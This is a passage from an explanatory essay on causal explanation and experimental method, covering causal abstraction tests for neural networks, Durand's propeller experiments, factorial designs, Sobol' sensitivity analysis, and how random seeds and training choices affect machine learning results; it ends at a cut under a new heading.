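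These replies work well against explanations that are too abstract. An engineer who reads that the database slowed down "because of searches, a failing disk or a backup job" doesn't know which problem to fix. The replies do less to show that a high-level explanation is better than a detailed one. Woodward claims only that it is "no worse" when the remaining detail is conditionally irrelevant, and he compares only explanations that people can produce. Richard Feynman helped create the theory that describes electrons, but in the 1950s he said he did not understand superconductivity, because nobody had yet worked out how it depends on what electrons do.

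Franklin-Hall therefore seems to be right that interventionism does not by itself make high-level explanations better. She discusses a proposal by the philosopher John Campbell to add a preference for variables that people can currently manipulate. This preference suits an engineer, who can limit searches but can't set the voltage on each of the server's transistors. As part of a general theory of explanation, it may look too dependent on human abilities.

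### Translating between levels

Computer scientists have a formal test, called causal abstraction, of whether a coarse description fits a detailed system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for research on the inner workings of trained models. The paper compares these models to the weather or an economy because they too have many small variables that interact in complicated ways.

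The test needs a translation from states of the detailed system to states of the coarse model. An experimenter can then get to a result by two routes. She can intervene on the detailed system, let it run and translate the outcome. Or she can translate the intervention, carry it out on the coarse model and let that run. The coarse model fits if both routes always end in the same place:

translation of (result of the detailed change) = result of (translation of the detailed change)

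Requests per second fail this test. Removing 50 lookups and removing 50 searches both translate into "reduce the load to 750", but only one of them ends the overload, so no coarse model can match both. If the translation is instead

work = lookups + 20 × searches

then a model with the single rule "overloaded above 2,500" matches in every case.

For a trained model, the coarse description is usually an algorithm that researchers think the network may have learnt. Suppose that a network can add three numbers, x, y and z. An engineer suspects that it first adds x and y, stores their sum S, and then adds z:

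S = x + y
output = S + z

She also suspects that a particular group of neurons stores S. She can test both ideas at once with an *interchange intervention*, which puts a value from one run of the network into another:

1. She runs the network on a "source" input, (4, 5, 6), and records the activations of those neurons. If she is right, they represent 4 + 5 = 9.
2. She runs it on a "base" input, (1, 2, 3), for which it normally outputs 6. This time she overwrites the same neurons with the recorded activations.
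3. She lets the network finish. In the algorithm, replacing the stored sum gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should also output 12.

If it still outputs 6, the neurons make no difference here. If it outputs 15, the answer for the source input, they probably also carry information about the third number.

An output of 12 suggests that the neurons hold the sum of the first two numbers, but does not prove it. The output would also be 12 if they held the sum of the last two numbers (1 + 11) or of the first and third (10 + 2). A source of (4, 6, 9) distinguishes the three possibilities, because the output would be 13 for the first two numbers, 16 for the last two, and 15 for the first and third. Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

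Networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons, each of which also helps to represent other things. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, which reversibly converts the activations into an equally long list of new numbers. They swap some of these numbers between runs and convert the result back into activations. Atticus Geiger and colleagues trained the map so that the network's outputs would match the algorithm's as often as possible. They used only linear maps, which in effect rotate the activations, because they assumed that networks encode information in a correspondingly simple way.

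### When the translation does the work

The definition of causal abstraction does not require a simple map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction the test becomes nearly empty. If the map can be as complicated as we like, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it, under four further assumptions:

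- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with sentences or digital images.
- Every layer of the network keeps enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, some set of activations would produce any given output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.

The second and third assumptions suggest why the result holds. A map could use the activations to identify the inputs, calculate the algorithm's output, and select activations that make the network produce that output. With such a map, the adding network would output 12 even if it never stored anything like the sum of x and y, because the map would have done the addition.

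Sutter and colleagues also showed that ordinary training can find maps that match too much. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to say whether the pairs were alike, meaning that both contained identical items or neither did. With linear maps, two plausible algorithms fitted the early layers much better than the third layer. An engineer might conclude that the network compared the items in the early layers. With more complicated maps, both algorithms fitted every layer almost perfectly. Even when the network was untrained and its numbers were still random, the most complicated map was more than 80% accurate.

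The task for the language models was to read that, for example, Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to somebody, and to continue with "Juana". Only the two larger of the four models discussed learnt to do this. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that checks the order in which the names appear and picks the other person. With a complicated map, the algorithm matched models of all four sizes, and matched them perfectly when they were untrained. The untrained models could not do the task at all, so a perfect match can't show that a model uses the algorithm.

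The proof shows only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new inputs. In the first task, a third algorithm never scored much above 50%, even with the complicated maps, though Sutter and colleagues suspect the maps were too small. Linear maps also gave more sensible results than the complicated ones. In the largest language model, they came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's.

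If researchers use only linear maps, they may miss some information, because there is growing evidence that networks encode some of it nonlinearly. But if they allow more complicated maps, they have no agreed way to decide how much complexity is too much. Researchers who trained separate classifiers to read information out of activations had the same problem earlier and never fully solved it. A partial safeguard is to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network. If the algorithm fits the copy just as well, the match is not evidence of what the network learnt.

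### Several descriptions of one network

A simple translation does not guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can calculate this either by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking for "first but not second" and for "second but not first".

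The network was small enough for the researchers to search every group of neurons. They tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions, and each fitted perfectly in several places. They also tried first finding parts of the network that could do the whole task alone, then asking what each part computed. They found many such parts, each with several consistent interpretations.

Several descriptions of a system are often compatible. One engineer can describe the database in units of work and another in lookups and searches, and both can be right. But Méloux and colleagues kept the behaviour and the type of explanation fixed, so their descriptions conflict. They attribute different intermediate steps to the same network, or locate the same steps in different neurons.

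Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. Someone who wants to know how the network really works will probably want one answer, but someone who only wants to predict and control it could accept any description that lets them do so. For an engineer who takes this practical view, two descriptions are equally good if they agree about the effect of the change she is planning. If they disagree, she can make the change on a test copy and see which is right.

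However, the perfect scores cover only interchange interventions, which replace activations with others that the network produces on its own inputs. An engineer who deletes neurons to make the network cheaper to run, or retrains it on new data, makes a different kind of change. Two descriptions with perfect scores might disagree about whether an essential step happens in a neuron she is about to delete, and she could not use the scores to decide which to believe.

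## How do engineers map what depends on what when theory is lacking?

An engineer who has two conflicting descriptions of a system, or none, can still change its features and record what happens. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of engineering, called the systematic version of this *parameter variation*, in which the engineer repeatedly tests a device while varying its shape or operating conditions in a planned way. John Smeaton tested model waterwheels this way in England in the 1750s. He found that the same amount of water, falling the same distance, does about twice as much work when it turns a wheel from above as when it pushes one from below.

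In *What engineers know and how they know it*, Vincenti (1990) devotes a chapter to the propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley ran from 1916 to 1926. He argues that parameter variation lets engineers design things for which no usable theory exists. In *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* (2025), Stacey, Eckert and colleagues call his book the best-known and most influential attempt to map what engineers know, although they think it has no proper place for methods.

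### Forty-eight propellers

A propeller has to suit both the engine that turns it and the aeroplane it pulls. Testing full-size propellers in flight was difficult, and Taylor, secretary of the American government's aeronautics committee, pointed out that nobody could risk many mistakes with a machine on which lives depended. Designers therefore wanted to predict performance from small models.

Durand, in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* (1918), describes the first round of tests, at Stanford University. The team shaped 48 two-bladed models by hand from sugar pine, each three feet across. The models differed in five respects:

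| Feature | Values tested |
|---|---|
| Pitch ratio | 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 |
| Pitch along the blade | uniform or variable |
| Average blade width, as a share of the radius | 0.15 or 0.20 |
| Outline of the blade | nearly straight or curved and tapering |
| Driving face of the blade | flat or cambered (hollowed) |

The pitch is how far the propeller would advance in one turn if it moved through air as a screw moves through wood, and the pitch ratio is the pitch divided by the diameter. The team made a model for each of the 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations of these values.

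In the wind tunnel, a fan drew air past the model propeller at a nearly steady speed, usually about 30 or 40 miles an hour, while a motor turned the propeller at a range of speeds. At each speed, the experimenters measured the thrust (the propeller's forward pull) and the torque (the turning effort it needs). They got the torque from the twist of a spring in the drive shaft. To read the twist, an operator moved an electrical contact around the shaft until a click in a telephone receiver showed that it lined up with another contact on the far side of the spring.

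Carving a wider blade is an intervention on blade width if the carver keeps the other features the same, but this is hard to do exactly. One three-foot model gave slightly higher readings than three similar models of other sizes, apparently because its shape differed slightly from theirs.

The experimenters also varied the width of the tunnel's air stream, because the stream has an edge, unlike open air, and might distort the results if it were too narrow. When they narrowed it from 5.5 feet to 4 feet, the same propeller's thrust and torque rose by 6 or 7%. There was no appreciable difference between 5 and 5.5 feet, so they treated the full stream as wide enough to represent open air.

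### From a model to a full-size propeller

The measurements would have been of little use if they had applied only to three-foot propellers in a light wind. Durand made them more general by plotting them against the ratio V/ND, where V is the forward speed, N the number of turns per second and D the diameter. This ratio is the distance the propeller moves forward in one turn, measured in diameters. He also divided the thrust T and the torque Q by quantities that allow for size, speed and the density of the air, ρ:

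thrust coefficient = T / (ρD²V²)
torque coefficient = Q / (ρD³V²)

If two propellers have the same shape and the same V/ND, their coefficients should be equal even if one is much larger. Durand's example is an eight-foot propeller with the shape of his first model, turning 1,200 times a minute on an aeroplane flying at 72 miles an hour (105.6 feet a second) at an altitude of 3,000 feet.

V/ND = 105.6 / (20 × 8) = 0.66

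At 0.66 the model's thrust coefficient was 0.00685, and at that altitude the air density is 0.071 pounds per cubic foot. The full-size thrust should therefore be

0.00685 × 0.071 × 8² × 105.6² ≈ 347 pounds

The same steps give a torque of 393 pound-feet. The engine must therefore supply about 90 horsepower, and the propeller converts 74% of it into useful work. In a 40-mile-an-hour wind, the experimenters would have had to spin the three-foot model at about 1,780 revolutions a minute to obtain these coefficients.

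The coefficients could depend on more than V/ND. Durand listed about fifteen properties of the propeller, the air and the motion that might matter. Even with identical shapes and surfaces, five conditions have to hold before a model's forces scale up exactly, and some of them conflict. Suppose a three-foot model represents a nine-foot propeller on an aeroplane flying at 100 miles an hour. To reproduce the effects of the air's viscosity (its internal friction), diameter times speed must be the same for both, so the model needs a wind of 300 miles an hour. But the speeds must be equal to reproduce the effects of the air's compressibility, so only a full-size model can meet both conditions.

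Durand left out viscosity because the flow around a propeller is so turbulent that he expected viscosity to make little difference. He judged that in many cases designers could also ignore compressibility and the bending of the blades. That left V/ND as the only ratio that had to match. He admitted that only experience, not abstract reasoning, could justify these omissions. His own tests gave some support, since propellers of the same shape with diameters of 30, 36, 42 and 48 inches had nearly the same coefficients. But a real propeller might have two or three times the diameter of the standard model. One aim of the project was to collect figures for comparison with full-size propellers in flight, and Durand and Lesley later compared flight and tunnel tests in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight* (1926).

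### Using the charts

Durand also drew the results on logarithmic charts that let designers solve practical problems with a ruler. A designer who knew the engine's power and rotation speed, the aeroplane's speed and the density of the air could choose one of the tested shapes, draw a few lines on its chart and read off the propeller's diameter, then its efficiency. She could then do the same for other shapes. Durand explained ten problems of this kind, each with a different pair of unknowns.

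Some patterns were simple. At a given V/ND, propellers with more pitch produced more thrust and absorbed more power. Flat blades were markedly more efficient than cambered ones. Other effects depended on V/ND. Wide blades tended to pull harder than narrow ones at low V/ND, when the aeroplane is moving slowly relative to the speed of its propeller, and less hard at high V/ND. A high pitch ratio gave the best maximum efficiency, but propellers with less pitch were more efficient at very low V/ND.

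The variable-pitch models followed a theoretical system proposed by the engineer Stefan Drzewiecki, in which every part of the blade meets the air at the same angle. Durand set the angle at three degrees, and these models were generally a little less efficient than those with uniform pitch. He noted that another angle might have done better, so the results counted against only the three-degree version of Drzewiecki's system.

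The charts had other gaps of this kind. All 48 models had two blades, and the experimenters mounted them well clear of any obstruction, whereas a propeller on the nose of an aeroplane has an engine and a body behind it. *Experimental Research on Air Propellers II* filled in part of the map with 16 more models that had other forms, sections or pitch ratios.

A designer could use the charts without knowing why a narrow blade is usually more efficient than a wide one. A separate study, *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests*, re-examined the data for insight into the mechanism. It compared the speed of the propeller's tips with the speed of the slipstream, the air that the propeller throws backwards. In flying conditions, the two speeds had a straight-line relationship whose slope depended mainly on the effective width of the blades. That relationship might help a designer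 with a width that nobody had tested, whereas with the charts alone she would have to guess between two curves.

### When is a theory usable?

Engineers did have theories of the propeller at the time. One treated each slice of a blade as a small wing and added up the forces on the slices, but it needed corrections, for example for the way the slices interfere with one another. *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory* calls the state of these corrections "far from satisfactory". They rested either on experiments or on uncertain assumptions, so a designer could not trust the theory to replace tests.

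Designers could still use the same theory to extend the test results. *Propeller design*, a later series of reports, modified the theory until its results matched measurements on thirteen models over their whole range. Designers could then apply it to any propeller of the same form they were likely to need.

A theory can also be correct about everything it covers and still mislead a designer. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, gives an example from his own work on supersonic wings in the late 1940s. Allen Puckett's calculations, which ignored friction, had suggested that a triangular wing would have much less drag if its thickest part, a ridge running across it, lay near the front rather than halfway back.

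Vincenti's team built one wing of each kind and tested them at about one and a half times the speed of sound. The wing with the ridge near the front had more drag, not less. To find out why, they coated both wings with a liquid, mainly glycerin, that dries faster under turbulent air than under smooth air. Smooth flow covered about three quarters of the wing with its ridge in the middle, but only about a quarter of the other. Moving the ridge forward reduced the drag from pressure, as Puckett had calculated, but it also made more of the flow turbulent, which increased the drag from friction.

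If friction had been the same on both wings, leaving it out would have made Puckett's figures too low without affecting the choice between them. A designer can therefore use an incomplete theory to compare two options as long as whatever it omits is about the same for both. Vincenti's team learned that the friction differed only when they tested the wings.

### Changing several things at once

Durand's set of models was what statisticians now call a *full factorial design*, an experiment that includes every combination of the chosen values. Starting from one standard design and changing one feature at a time would have required only seven models: the standard one, two more for the other pitch ratios, and one for each of the other four features.

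The 48 models included 24 pairs that differed only in camber. In these pairs, the cambered blades absorbed between 11% and 35% more power than the flat ones, and the difference was greater for narrow blades than for wide ones. Seven models would have included only one such pair, so an engineer would have found a single figure in that range and could not have known that it depended on blade width.

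When the effect of one variable depends on the value of another, statisticians say that the two variables *interact*. Demand and the retry limit interact strongly in the retry service, as four figures from the earlier calculations show:

| Attempts per second | Retry limit 0 | Retry limit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 requests per second | 800 | 808 |
| 1,100 requests per second | 1,100 | 2,262 |

Suppose an engineer starts at the top left and changes one thing at a time. Raising the limit adds 8 attempts and raising demand adds 300, so she expects 1,108 attempts if both go up. The real figure is 2,262. The extra 1,154 attempts come from the interaction between the two changes, which she can detect only by testing the fourth combination.

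Interactions also make it harder to find the best settings. AVL, a company that develops engines, warns in its training slides that testers who change one factor at a time can end up with different "best" settings depending on where they start. A tester might find the best timing for one camshaft position, then the best camshaft position for that timing, and never try the combination that beats both. According to Power Magazine, designed experiments need far fewer runs on the test stand than changing one factor at a time. Although the earlier comparison was of 48 models with only seven, the seven would each need many repeat tests to estimate the effects as precisely, because every run in a factorial design helps to estimate every effect.

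The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Ten features with two values each have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million, so engineers often run a carefully chosen fraction of them. For instance, an engineer with three switches, A, B and C, could run four of the eight combinations by turning C on only when A and B are both on or both off. Each switch is then on in two runs and off in two. But if the results are better whenever C is on, she can't tell whether C helped or whether A and B work best in matching positions. She saves four runs by assuming that one of these effects is negligible.

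Changing one variable at a time works when the variables do not interact. Their separate effects then add up, so this shorter experiment gives the right answer for every combination. Whether an engineer should use it or test combinations directly depends mainly on how strong the interactions are and how much her measurements vary by chance. She often doesn't know how strong the interactions are until she has tested for them.

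Tests of trained models can also be factorial experiments. *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, the 2026 proposal for scoring steering vectors across languages, amounts to one with two factors, whether the vector is on and which of five languages the prompt is in. Suppose that turning the vector on changes the measured behaviour by 40 points in English and by an average of 10 points in the other four languages. The score is then 10/40, or 0.25, so steering and language interact strongly. A developer who tried the vector in English, then the unsteered model in Korean, would have changed one factor at a time. Even if both tests looked fine, she wouldn't know what the vector does in Korean.

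### Dividing up the variation

Engineers often experiment on a computer model instead of the real system because running the model costs less than carving a propeller. They can then do thousands of runs and vary all the inputs across their whole ranges. *Global sensitivity analysis* uses these runs to estimate how much each input contributes to the variation in the output. The most widely used measures are named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'.

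The analyst first gives each input a range and a probability for each value in it. If the inputs vary independently, the output Y has some overall variance, Var(Y), which measures how widely it spreads around its average. The *first-order index* of an input Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output when Xᵢ is fixed at one value and all the other inputs vary. The analyst calculates this average for every value of Xᵢ and measures how much the averages differ. If they hardly differ, Xᵢ has little effect on average, and its index is close to zero.

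The *total index* also counts the input's part in interactions:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

This time the analyst fixes every input except Xᵢ, measures how much the output still varies, and averages the result over all possible values of the other inputs.

A small example shows why she needs both. Let

Y = X₁ + X₂ × X₃

and let each input vary independently between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. The variance of each input is 1/3. The product X₂ × X₃ has a variance of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so

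Var(Y) = 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9

When X₁ is held fixed, the average output equals X₁, because the product averages zero. The variance of these averages is 1/3, and dividing it by the output variance, 4/9, gives a first-order index of 0.75. When X₂ is held fixed, the average output is zero at every value, because X₃ is as often negative as positive. The first-order indices of X₂ and X₃ are therefore both zero.

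For the total index of X₂, fix X₁ and X₃. The output then varies only through X₂ × X₃, with a variance of X₃² × 1/3. Averaged over X₃, this is 1/9, and dividing by 4/9 gives 0.25. The full results are:

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0.25 |
| X₃ | 0 | 0.25 |

The total indices add up to 1.25, because the interaction counts towards both X₂ and X₃.

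The first-order and total indices suit different decisions. Suppose an engineer is unsure of the inputs and can pay to measure one of them exactly. The first-order index gives the share of the variance she can expect to remove by measuring that input, so X₁ is the obvious choice. Measuring X₂ alone would not help on average, though measuring X₂ and X₃ together would remove a quarter of the variance. If she instead wants to simplify the model by fixing an input at a constant, she should use the total index. X₂ has a first-order index of zero, but fixing it at zero would delete the product and make X₃ irrelevant as well.

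### How many runs does it take?

For a formula this short, an analyst can find the indices with a pencil. With a real simulator she has to estimate them from runs, and the usual method takes N(k + 2) runs for k inputs:

1. She draws a list of N random settings of all the inputs, and a second list in the same way. Running the model on both lists takes 2N runs.
2. For each input, she makes a copy of the first list but takes that one input's values from the second. Running the model on the k copies takes another kN runs.
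3. To estimate an input's total index, she compares the first list with the copy for that input. Each pair of runs differs only in that input. Half the average squared difference in output, divided by the overall variance, is the total index.
4. To estimate its first-order index, she compares the copy with the second list, since those pairs have only that input in common. She measures how far their outputs rise and fall together.

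In the worked example, replacing X₂ with a new random value changes the output by X₃ times the change in X₂. The square of this change averages 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. Half of that is 1/9, and dividing by 4/9 gives 0.25, as before.

Step 3 changes one input at a time, as the seven-model experiment does, but from N random starting points instead of one.

N is often 1,000 or more. A simulator with 20 inputs then needs 22,000 runs, which would take about 15 days at one minute each. In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a way to sort the inputs with fewer runs. The analyst starts at a random setting, changes one input by a fixed step, and divides the change in output by the size of the step. Morris called the result an elementary effect. From the new setting she changes the next input, and so on until she has changed each input once. This takes k + 1 runs for k inputs. Ten random starts with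 20 inputs take 210 runs.

She then looks at the average size of each input's effects and at how much they vary. In the worked example, the effect of X₁ is 1 wherever she starts. The effect of X₂ equals the value of X₃, so it ranges from −1 to 1. If she averaged these effects with their signs, they would cancel out and X₂ would seem not to matter, so analysts usually ignore the signs, which gives X₂ an average effect of about 0.5. She can also tell from the wide spread that the effect is not constant, but not whether the cause is an interaction or a curved response to X₂.

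Morris's method ranks the inputs but does not give their shares of the variance. Analysts therefore often use it to discard inputs that hardly matter. If it reduced 20 inputs to five, the full calculation would need 7,000 runs instead of 22,000.

### Tests that never leave the centre

Many analysts still vary one input at a time from a single starting point, usually the middle of every range. In the worked example, the middle is zero for all three inputs. Moving X₂ from −1 to 1 then doesn't change the output, because X₃ is zero and so is their product, and the same happens when X₃ is moved. The analyst would conclude that the output depends on X₁ alone, although the other two inputs account for a quarter of its variance.

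Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, use geometry to show how little of the space such tests cover. Picture two inputs as the sides of a square. Tests that start in the centre and change one input at a time lie on a cross, and every point on the cross is inside the largest circle that fits in the square. The circle covers 79% of the square, which may not sound too bad. With three inputs, the largest sphere fills 52% of the cube. The share shrinks quickly as inputs are added:

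| Number of inputs | Share of the space inside the largest sphere |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.25% |

The rest of the space lies towards the corners, where several inputs are far from their middle values at once. Saltelli (2016) likens testing a ten-input model this way to "total blindness" about how the model behaves when all the inputs can move freely. He recommends spreading the test points as evenly as possible over the whole space.

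If a model's inputs do not interact, tests that change one input at a time are enough to work out what happens when several change together, even if those tests cover only a tiny part of the input space. "Total blindness" is therefore too strong for such models. But these tests alone give an analyst no evidence that the inputs don't interact. The retry service was overloaded when demand and the retry limit were both high. Accidents often come from such combinations, because engineers have usually dealt with the single changes that cause trouble on their own.

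### What the indices leave out

Sobol' indices describe a model over the ranges that the analyst chose. If X₂ in the worked example varies from 0 to 2 instead of from −1 to 1, the first-order index of X₃ rises from 0 to 0.43, even though the function and the range of X₃ are unchanged. Because X₂ now averages 1, raising X₃ usually raises the output, whereas before it was equally likely to raise or lower the output.

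Saltelli describes a case where the range chosen for an input mattered. To assess the safety of a planned store for radioactive waste at Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, analysts built a model out of 286 smaller ones. They assumed that water would seep slowly down through the rock to the waste. Later evidence suggested that the rock might be about 10,000 times as permeable as they had assumed. An analyst who varied the permeability only within its original range would have learnt nothing about how the store would behave if the new evidence was right, even with the best method and unlimited computing time.

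The indices also summarise variation, so an engineer cannot use them to answer a particular what-if question. Suppose she wants to know what will happen if X₃ rises from 0 to 1 while X₂ is at 1. The output goes up by 1 in the worked example but down by 1 in the model Y = X₁ − X₂ × X₃, even though the two models have exactly the same indices. She therefore cannot tell from the indices whether the change would help or harm. To find out, she has to run the model twice, once at each setting. The thousands of runs used to compute the indices help her decide which inputs to examine this way.

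A sensitivity analysis describes the model, and the real system may behave differently. Over thousands of runs, a sensitivity analysis of Puckett's theory would have shown that the drag on a wing depends strongly on the position of the ridge and falls as the ridge moves forward. It could not have identified friction as important because the theory did not include it. Durand's carved propellers avoided this problem because real air flowed over them, so every property of the air had its effect whether or not he had thought of it.

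But even a physical experiment shows the effects only of variables that somebody changes or allows to change. Thompson's evolved circuit would have seemed insensitive to temperature if he had tested it only within the range in which it evolved. As with the processor chip, the experimenter needs some idea of what might matter. Durand had no theory that could reliably predict a propeller's thrust, but he knew enough physics to list the properties that might affect it and say which ones he was neglecting. An engineer who takes over an unfamiliar program may have no such list, and she won't think to vary the retry service's timer if she doesn't know it exists.

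## How well can developers foresee what a change in training will do?

Developers can change every setting of a model's training, but they often learn that a setting mattered only when a result surprises them. A *training run* is one complete execution of the training program. The network starts with random numbers, and the program works through the data in random order, adjusting the numbers slightly at each step to reduce the *loss*, a measure of how far the network's predictions are from the right answers. *Hyperparameters* are settings developers choose beforehand, such as the size of the network or of each adjustment.

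The *random seed* is a number from which the computer generates a run's random choices. *GzDRL* (2026) reports that five runs with the same seed on a hovering task in a robot simulator produced learning curves that coincided, while five runs with different seeds produced curves that spread widely. Nobody has a good reason to prefer one seed to another. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five seeds over many language tasks and found none that was generally better.

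If a choice that a developer thought was irrelevant changes the outcome, she didn't know everything the outcome depends on. Researchers have found many such choices over the past decade.

### Early findings

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions, and training makes the actions that earn rewards more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments that used this method to teach simulated bodies to run and hop. In one, the researchers ran the same algorithm ten times on a running task, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will differ more than others, so we shouldn't take the p-value literally. But researchers at the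 time often compared algorithms on fewer than five runs each.

Other choices mattered even more. With one algorithm, a small network for choosing actions scored 2,790 on the hopping task and a larger one scored 61. Enlarging the algorithm's second network, which estimated future rewards, made hardly any difference. Henderson and colleagues found a likely reason for the low score. By one measure, each update changed the larger action network's behaviour about 34 times as much as the smaller one's, so other hyperparameters probably had to change along with the size. They also tested three implementations of the same algorithm with networks of the same size, which scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on the running task. A developer who knew only the algorithm and the network size would not have known enough to predict the score.

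Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, divided up the variation much as a sensitivity analysis does. They studied five tasks in image recognition, language and biology. For each source of randomness, they trained each model 200 times, varying only that source. The largest source was which examples happened to be in the data. The starting numbers and the order of the data each usually caused less than half as much variance. Automatic searches for good hyperparameters, repeated 20 times, added about as much variance as the starting numbers did.

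The total variation was about as large as the typical improvement researchers had been publishing as progress. Bouthillier and colleagues recommended varying as many arbitrary choices as possible from run to run, because averaging more runs cannot remove the effect of a choice that every run shares.

### Models that pass the same test

Developers usually test a model on new examples of the same kind as its training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. The models did almost equally well on the standard test, but not on ImageNet-C, an existing benchmark made of altered copies of the test images:

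| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Blurred by motion | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The models' scores on the standard test were barely related to their scores on pixelated images, so a developer could not have found the best model for pixelated images by choosing the one with the highest standard score. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test. This is a problem when those models behave differently elsewhere.

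Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of training data that reward the wrong rule. For example, one model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around lesions they suspect. Training on such pictures rewards using the ink, so a developer who finds the fault in one model can expect it in the next. An underspecified procedure, by contrast, can produce both sound and faulty models. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the seed. The models differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test, so a hospital with that camera might get a good model or a poor one depending on the seed.

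### How much of the variation is noise?

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), Jordan argues that different runs make roughly independent errors, as if each run tossed a separate, weighted coin for every test example. Suppose a test has 10,000 images, and each run has a 50% chance of getting each of 1,000 borderline images right. The number of borderline images that a run gets right then has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 16, or 0.16% of the test. A model that scores 0.16 percentage points above average was lucky on these images and will probably do no better than the others on new ones. This variation is harmless, but it can mislead someone who is comparing two training methods.

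The results of D'Amour and colleagues suggest where this argument fails. On standard images, their models' accuracy varied about as much as independent errors would predict. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings, it varied more (p = 0.002). On the 50,000 pixelated images, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 percentage points, but the actual figure was 2.4, so some of the models really were better at recognising pixelated images.

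Even real differences between seeds don't prove that developers understand training poorly, because people can understand a system completely and still be unable to predict it. Take the rule

next x = 4x(1 − x)

and start one sequence at 0.3 and another at 0.3001. The gap between them roughly doubles at each step, on average, so after about 13 steps the second sequence is no guide to the first. Someone who knows the rule but has measured the starting value to only four decimal places can't say where the sequence will be at step 50. But she can prove that, for almost every starting value, the long-run average is one half.

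Training seems similar in some respects. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much the loss of small language models varied across random seeds. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the order of the data varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, their variances would add, and varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Each estimate rests on only five models, but the pattern fits earlier findings that a tiny disturbance is enough to produce most of the variation between runs.

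A developer who expects results to vary with the seed, and knows by how much, has missed nothing, just like a physicist who knows that an electron goes left or right at random. The variation shows a gap in the developer's understanding if she had assumed that the seed made no difference, or if she knows the size of the variation only for the standard test. It also matters whether she can calculate that size or has to measure it. Jordan made some progress on calculating it by relating the variance to how well the networks' predictions, taken over many runs, match how often each label is correct.

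### What stays steady in language models

Developers can often predict the average loss of a large language model before they train it. They train several smaller models and fit a curve, called a *scaling law*, to the way the loss falls as the models grow. Suppose, to use invented figures, that models with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion adjustable numbers reach losses of 4, 3 and 2.5. The improvement halves each time, so the developers would predict 2.25 for a model with 10 billion. They can also save money by tuning hyperparameters on a small model, rescaling some of them, and using them on a large one (*hyperparameter transfer*). Both methods resemble Durand's use of three-foot propellers to design larger ones, and they share its weakness, which is that an effect that is negligible at the small size may matter at the large one.

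Changing the random seed does little to upset such predictions. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes 45 new training runs at five model sizes, all but a few of which developed in very similar ways. But an average score can stay steady while the individual scores change. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), three copies of a model were trained on different data for the last tenth of the run. They averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 over ten tests, but scored 64.8, 63.1 and 63.4 on one test of common sense.

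The effect of a deliberate change can be just as uneven. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested training a model on artificial strings of symbols before giving it ordinary text. Across three seeds, this raised a larger model's average score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The effect on a test of grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a developer who ran the experiment once might have concluded either that the method harmed grammar or that it helped. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) found that with smaller models, identical set-ups often produced a gain in one run and a loss in another.

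The effects of a change in training seem easier to foresee in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike again, but the smaller models' never did. Predictions were also more alike for common words than for rare ones.

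### How many runs does a comparison need?

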